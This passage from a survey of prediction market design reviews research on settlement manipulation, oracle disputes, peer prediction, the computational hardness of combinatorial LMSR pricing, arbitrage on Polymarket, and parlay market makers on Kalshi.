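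Traders on Polymarket found a quicker way to change an outcome. In February 2026, the exchange launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. At first, the payout depended on a single reading of Bitcoin's price. Someone who held the contract could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push that reading above the starting price and collect the payout. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

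After the launch, the net flow of orders on Binance in the final ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was still close to even as in the others. Within ten seconds, about a quarter of the price move had reversed in the close windows and a tenth in the others, whereas a move caused by real news should have lasted.

Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When late orders in these windows went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning just before the close, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months and broke even in the others, while retail traders lost $7.6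 million.

The profit figures are weaker evidence than the order flow, because a burst of trading on real news would also overturn some bets, and Dai and colleagues chose the 821 accounts partly because those accounts had won. Dai and colleagues also considered whether the late orders came from professionals protecting themselves against losses on contracts they had sold. But such traders would buy Bitcoin gradually, and they would have almost nothing to protect once one side was nearly certain to win.

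The best evidence comes from a rule change. In August, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the result only a sixth as much, and the late surge in orders largely disappeared. Using the same method, Dai and colleagues found 921 manipulating accounts that made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change. The same accounts made $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Accounts chosen for their winnings usually do worse later, but this would not explain why the surge in orders also subsided. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which had also settled on a single price reading, had shown only a 7% increase in late orders and no reversal.

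Earlier studies found that someone who pushes a market's price away from the truth attracts better-informed traders, who profit by pushing it back. But this doesn't protect against a manipulator who changes the event itself. Averaging the settlement price makes such a change more expensive, without requiring the exchange to pay anyone a bonus.

A manipulator can also corrupt the decision about what happened, rather than influence the event itself. When someone disputes a result on Polymarket, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote on it. In a March 2025 market, traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The market had about $7 million in trades, and the vote settled it as "Yes" although there was no qualifying agreement, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. They propose that voters put up a deposit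 at least as large as the possible gain from a false result, and lose it if a later review finds that they voted wrongly. In their simulations with past Polymarket data, 99% of the markets that met this deposit requirement needed rewards of at most about $120 to attract enough voters, under moderate assumptions about the cost of checking the facts. The design still depends on a reviewer whom everyone trusts.

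Markets that guide decisions create another reason to lie, which Othman and Sandholm analysed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Suppose a company will choose whichever of two advertising campaigns has the higher predicted chance of success, and will cancel all bets on the other. The market puts campaign A at 80%, which Alice knows is right, and campaign B at 50%, which she knows should be 75%. If she corrects B honestly, the company still picks A and she earns nothing. If she raises B to 81%, the company picks B, and she expects to make 0.12b despite overstating its chances. Chen, Kash and colleagues gave a remedy in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The company chooses at random, gives every option some chance, and divides the payments by the probability of the option it chose. If B has a 5% chance of being chosen, bets on it pay 20 times as much, so Alice expects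 the same profit from an honest forecast as if the company were sure to choose B. However, the company must sometimes run the campaign it thinks is worse.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction handles questions with no verifiable outcome, such as whether a film is good, by comparing people's answers with one another. In the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), the operator knows how people's signals, or private impressions, are related. When Alice reports her signal, the operator uses it to forecast how likely Bob is to have each possible signal, scores that forecast against Bob's report, and pays Alice the score. If Bob is honest, Alice does best by being honest too.

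In the earlier product test, if Alice's test reads "high", there is a 66% probability that Bob's does too. With a logarithmic score, and if Bob reports honestly, she expects −0.64 if she reports "high" and −0.77 if she reports "low". But if everyone always says "high", each of them gets log 0.66 = −0.41. They all earn more than they would by being honest, no one gains by changing their report, and the operator learns nothing. Jurca and Faltings later showed that comparing each answer with several others can make honesty the only equilibrium.

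The operator also has to know the probabilities. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) removes this requirement, though it still assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. She earns more if her answer is more common than people predicted, and more if her own prediction is accurate. Someone who holds an opinion tends to expect more people to share it than others would predict, so she has reason to report it.

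Later methods learn the probabilities from answers to many similar questions. Wang and Yu's (2026) tutorial, *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, traces this approach to Kong and Schoenebeck (2019), among others. One version pays two people according to how much their answers reveal about each other's. Someone who always says "high" reveals nothing and so earns nothing, and no other way of distorting answers can increase the total payment. However, if everyone swaps "high" and "low", they earn as much as they would by answering honestly. The tutorial also lists a 2024 proposal by Lu and colleagues to use a large language model to supply the missing probabilities.

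*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) extends prediction markets to questions whose outcomes can't be verified. It assumes that traders' signals are conditionally independent and that each new trader still has enough information to add. Ordinary markets also reward immediate honesty under the first assumption.

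## Pricing bets on combinations of events

Suppose separate markets give a candidate a 50% chance of winning Ohio and a 50% chance of winning Florida. Even if both prices are right, her chance of winning both states could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, depending on how the two results are correlated. A combinatorial market accepts bets on such combinations. It derives every price from a single set of probabilities for the joint outcomes, so traders can express what they know about correlations and the prices are consistent with one another.

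Take an LMSR with b = 100 and four equally likely outcomes: the candidate wins both states, only Ohio, only Florida, or neither. A trader buys 100 shares of "Ohio and Florida". She pays 100 × log((e + 3)/4) = $35.74, and the probabilities change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio and Florida | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Each of the other three outcomes | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Ohio | 0.50 | 0.65 |
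| Florida, if she wins Ohio | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Florida, if she loses Ohio | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trader bet only on the pair, but the price of a bet on Ohio alone also rose, because it is the sum of the prices of the two outcomes in which the candidate wins Ohio. The last two rows show the correlation between the two states, which separate markets on each state cannot represent.

Racetracks and stock exchanges process related bets separately. A horse that wins also finishes in the top two, so a bet on the top two should never be cheaper than a bet on the win, but racetracks leave bettors to notice and correct such prices. Chen and Pennock regard this arbitrage as a waste of traders' effort because it adds no information about the race. Processing the bets together also lets the exchange hold less of traders' money. Someone who bets against horse A winning and against horse B winning can lose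 only one of the two bets, so the exchange needn't hold a deposit for both.

The operator doesn't need a larger subsidy to offer bets on combinations. In the example she can lose at most 100 × log 4 = $138.63, the same as in two separate markets. Hanson pointed out that this holds for any number of yes-or-no events. With b = 100, she can lose at most $3,466 in a joint market on all 50 states, the same as in 50 separate markets, but the joint market's prices are difficult to compute.

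### Which bets have prices that a computer can find

To price a bet under the LMSR, the operator adds up the weights exp(q/b) of all outcomes in which the bet wins and divides by the total for all outcomes. This is easy for the 539 possible electoral-vote totals. But the 50 states have 2⁵⁰ joint results, about 1.1 quadrillion, and a computer that adds a billion numbers a second would need 13 days to price one bet. A race among ten horses has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and a bet that horse A finishes ahead of horse B wins in half of them. The same computer could add those weights quickly, but it would need 77 years for a race among 20 horses.

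*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) showed that LMSR pricing is #P-hard for several simple kinds of bet, even if a shortcut avoids the sum. This means that pricing these bets is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which can be hard even when finding one solution is easy.

Papireddygari and colleagues prove the same hardness result for the market maker with logarithmic utility by connecting prices with counting. They write the formula as a list of conditions, such as "Ohio or Florida" and "Nevada or not Ohio", and suppose traders have bought a huge number of shares in each one. The outcomes that meet every condition then have the most shares and split nearly all the probability equally. If one of these outcomes costs a tenth of a cent, the formula has about 1,000 solutions. Anyone who could compute prices quickly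 could therefore count solutions quickly, which computer scientists think is impossible in general.

A designer can respond by restricting what people may bet on. Chen and Pennock review four such betting languages:

| Language | Example of a bet | Exact LMSR price |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Ohio and Florida but not Virginia | #P-hard, and in general hard even to approximate |
| Tournament | Team A reaches the semifinal | Quick for this kind of bet, hard for more general ones |
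| Permutation | Horse A finishes third; horse A beats horse B | #P-hard for both kinds |
| Taxonomy | A site's basketball pages get 100,000 to 150,000 views | Quick, but hard after slight extensions |

The operator can compute prices quickly when the sum breaks into small pieces. In a knockout tournament, the possible winners of a match depend only on the two matches that feed into it, so the operator can work up the bracket and keep one subtotal for each team in each round. With 64 teams, this takes 384 subtotals instead of a sum over 2⁶³ possible tournaments. Page views have a similar structure. The total for sports is the sum of the totals for football, basketball and so on, so the operator can combine the branches one level at a time. A horse race has no such structure, because if one horse finishes third, no other horse can.

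Matching buyers with sellers can be computationally easier than quoting prices. If people bet only on which positions a horse will finish in, and accept partly filled orders, an auctioneer can find all the acceptable trades quickly, while computing the LMSR price remains #P-hard. But with so many possible bets, two people will rarely want opposite sides of the same one, so Chen and Pennock doubt that a combinatorial market could work without a market maker.

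In *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities*, Hossain, Wang and Yu (2024) found a general test for whether a betting language lets the market operator compute LMSR prices without going through every outcome. She can do so if the language's VC dimension stays bounded as outcomes multiply. The VC dimension is the largest number of outcomes that the allowed bets can separate in every possible way. It is two for bets on ranges of a single number, because no range can include the lowest and highest of three vote totals but leave out the middle one. For Boolean bets and bets on one horse beating another, the VC dimension is unbounded, so the operator can't avoid going through every outcome.

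For bets on ranges of one number, the work of pricing grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so a million outcomes take about 20 steps. For bets on two numbers at once, such as the prices of two shares, a method by Hossain and colleagues takes about 1,000 steps for a million combinations. They showed that a much faster method for the logarithmic scoring rule would give an implausibly fast way to multiply matrices. However, they found a much faster method for two numbers using the quadratic scoring rule, so the choice of scoring rule affects computation as well as incentives.

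### Settling for approximate prices

Chen and Pennock recommended estimating prices by sampling, as Yahoo!'s Predictalot system did, so that traders wouldn't be confined to betting languages whose exact prices can be computed quickly. The operator draws random outcomes from the market's current probabilities and counts how often the bet wins. If a bet that pays $1 wins in 3,000 of 10,000 draws, its estimated price is 30 cents.

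They also acknowledged that the sampling problem was difficult and unsolved, and that a careless operator could let traders win without limit. If the estimate for one bet varies between 29 and 31 cents, a trader can repeatedly buy at 29 and sell at 31. For a bet with a one-in-a-million chance, 10,000 draws will contain no win 99% of the time, so the operator would usually give shares away. Drawing the outcomes is also hard, because past trades affect the probabilities in complicated ways.

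Chen and Pennock also warn that when people can bet on almost anything, they spread their attention and money over a nearly limitless number of bets. The operator has to weigh this against the information she hopes to gain.

Researchers have since tried several ways to avoid this computation. Xia and Pennock (2011) published a sampling method for tournaments. It assumes that the probabilities can be described by a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each event directly to only a few others. Laskey and colleagues (2018) extended this approach to subjects other than tournaments, for trades that leave the network's links unchanged. Prices are quick to compute if there are few links, but someone has to decide in advance which events to link.

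Another approach gives up some consistency. To be consistent with probabilities, prices must satisfy a long list of inequalities. For example, "Ohio and Florida" can't cost more than Ohio, and the price of Ohio plus the price of Florida, minus the price of the pair, can't exceed $1. With many events, the list is too long to enforce in full. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013) treated pricing as a convex optimization problem, which an operator can simplify by enforcing only a manageable part of the list. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012) built a market maker that adds inequalities as it needs them. Unlike separate markets, it passes some information between related bets, but it leaves some arbitrage. Kroer and colleagues (2016) removed arbitrage with integer programming, but with no guarantee on how long the computation takes.

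Papireddygari and colleagues returned to sampling in 2026, for the market maker with logarithmic utility. The cost function C for this market maker must satisfy an equation that averages log(C − q) over all outcomes, where q is the number of shares in each. The algorithm starts with an estimate of C, approximates the average from a random sample of outcomes, and adjusts C. The outcomes with the most shares could badly distort the approximation, because the logarithm falls steeply as C − q approaches zero, so the algorithm computes their contribution exactly. This requires finding the largest number of shares in any outcome and how many outcomes have that number. Papireddygari and colleagues give a fast way to find both for bets on ranges of a number. Their fallback for other bets guarantees an answer only within a factor of 64, which they say could be catastrophic for the operator.

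Errors in C don't accumulate, because the algorithm recalculates C from the share counts after every trade. However, the guarantee applies to C, while a trader pays the difference between two values of C. If C is $10,000, an error of 0.1% is $10, which could exceed the cost of a small order. Traders could therefore still exploit the approximation.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket has separate order books, so it depends largely on arbitrageurs to keep prices consistent. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) estimated how much these arbitrageurs earned on markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. To find logically related markets, they used a language model to compare the possible outcomes of pairs of markets. The model flagged 1,576 of 46,360 pairs about the 2024 American elections as dependent, but only 13 remained after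 an automatic check and a manual review. One of these pairs consisted of a market on who would win the popular vote and a market on whether the popular-vote winner would become president.

Arbitrageurs made about $39.6 million, nearly all of it within single markets. For example, they bought Yes and No on the same question for less than a dollar together, or bought No on several candidates when the Yes prices added up to more than a dollar. The cross-market profits that Saguillo and colleagues list total only about $95,000. An ordinary LMSR over the candidates in each race would have prevented most of the arbitrage without the hard computation described in this section.

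The $95,000 is a poor measure of what a combinatorial market would add, though. The study looked for strict logical links and set aside weaker ones, such as the link between winning a swing state and winning the presidency. Prices of 50 cents for both Ohio and Florida are consistent with any correlation between the two results, so an arbitrageur has nothing to correct. The $39.6 million may be too high, because Saguillo and colleagues counted a user's trades within about an hour as one operation, and prices can move in that time.

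Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter matching and looked only at linked outcomes of the same event. They found $1.12 million in profit on markets listed up to the end of 2025. They focus on what the exchange allows traders to do with mispriced shares. In a race between A, B and C, No on A plus No on B always pays the same as $1 plus Yes on C. Polymarket lets traders immediately convert the first bundle into the second, but not the reverse. Traders earned $1.086 million of the total through strategies that used this conversion, and only $32,000 by buying complete sets and waiting for the result, which ties up money.

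In order-book data from April and May 2026, mispricing was much rarer on the side the converter supports. Gebele and colleagues built a prototype that converts in both directions. So an exchange can make its prices more consistent by changing its rules for swapping shares, even if it keeps its order books.

### Parlays without a shared price

Bets on combinations have still become popular in the form of parlays, which pay only if several events (the "legs") all turn out as named. Kalshi introduced them in late September 2025. They grew from under 3% of the exchange's volume to about 22% in six months, according to a Sportico report cited in *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026). Outside dealers, not Kalshi, set the prices. A customer names the legs, the dealers reply with quotes, and the customer accepts one or declines them all.

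In *ParlayMarket*, Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) requested quotes for 33 two-leg parlays, each combining a basketball game with a tennis match. The two results should be nearly independent, so a fair price for the parlay is about the product of the two legs' prices. All 33 quotes exceeded this product, and 13 exceeded the price of the cheaper leg. Nobody should pay more for a parlay than for its cheaper leg, which wins whenever the parlay does. The quotes are useless as forecasts, and because they include the dealers' markup, they don't show what the dealers believed either.

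Trading on Kalshi also supports the survey's warning about scattered attention. In one week of September 2026, customers made 11.4 million trades in 5.76 million different parlays, or about two trades per parlay. Only 16% of the trades had two legs, half had more than five, and the longest parlay had 388.

Rana and colleagues propose to replace the dealers' separate quotes with a single model. ParlayMarket stores one number θ for each event and one number W for each pair of events. It gives a joint outcome x, where xᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't, a probability proportional to

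exp(Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ).

This is the Ising model from physics. For 50 events, it uses 1,275 numbers instead of 2⁵⁰. After each trade, the algorithm adjusts these numbers so that its price for the bet moves towards the trader's price, and all other prices move with it. The prices are consistent as long as the operator computes them exactly, because they all come from the same probabilities.

That condition is hard to meet. An LMSR that had sold only bets on single events and pairs would have probabilities of this form, so exact pricing still involves the same counting problem. In their test on Kalshi data, Rana and colleagues used a separate model for each game and an approximate calculation.

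In their theory, the operator's expected loss grows at most with the square of M, the number of events, if informed traders bet on all the parlays. They argue that no design can avoid this growth, because there are M(M − 1)/2 correlations to learn. But a single LMSR over all joint outcomes, if anyone could run it, would lose at most bM log 2, so their claim can hold only for designs that give each parlay its own liquidity. ParlayMarket also needs parlay trades to learn the correlations. In simulations where traders bet only on single events, it lost more than separate market makers did.

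The Kalshi test covered six basketball games on one day in March 2026. At their actual prices, the dealers would have earned $244,191 on 5,436 trades. ParlayMarket, acting as one more dealer, would have taken 3,973 of those trades and earned $113,985, with a better ratio of profit to risk. The test included only trades that customers had already accepted at the dealers' prices, so it can't show which other bets people would have made at ParlayMarket's prices.

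The Low-Order Parlay Market Maker (LOPMM) keeps a separate LMSR book for every traded combination of legs, but each book builds on the books for the smaller combinations it contains. Suppose a trader thinks that two events each have a 70% chance of happening and that there is a 50% chance of both happening. The operator first moves the two single-event books from 50% to 70%. The pair book then quotes 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so she moves it only one point further. With b = 100, that last step costs her $2.02 if both events happen. Moving a stand-alone pair book from 25% to 50% would cost her $69.31 in the same case.

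Moshrefi and colleagues replayed the parlay trades from 83 professional basketball games, with b = 10. Separate books lost $174,050 beyond the result of the single-event markets, while LOPMM earned $31 and did better in 64 of the games. The separate books are a weak baseline because they don't use the single-event prices, which any dealer would use as a starting point. In the full set of basketball trades from which the replay drew, 95.7% had only two legs, a far higher share than on Kalshi as a whole. This matters because the computation for a trade with m legs grows as 5ᵐ, from about 390,000 steps for eight legs, the most the replay allowed, to 1.2 billion for thirteen.

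LOPMM's prices add up to one within each book, but they can be inconsistent across books. If someone in the example now lowers the first event to 50%, the second event's probability is still 70% in its own book, while the prices in the pair book imply 69%. At those quoted prices, a trader could pay 99 cents to bet on both outcomes of the second event and collect a dollar whichever one occurs.

LOPMM's losses also grow at most with the square of the number of events, but the guarantees on those losses assume that traders are informed and report honestly. A trade in a single-event book changes the price in the pair book without anyone paying into the pair book. Traders may therefore be able to profit repeatedly from a cycle of trades that returns prices to where they began. Moshrefi and colleagues say an operator would have to prevent such loops before using the design with real customers,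 but they leave open how to do so.
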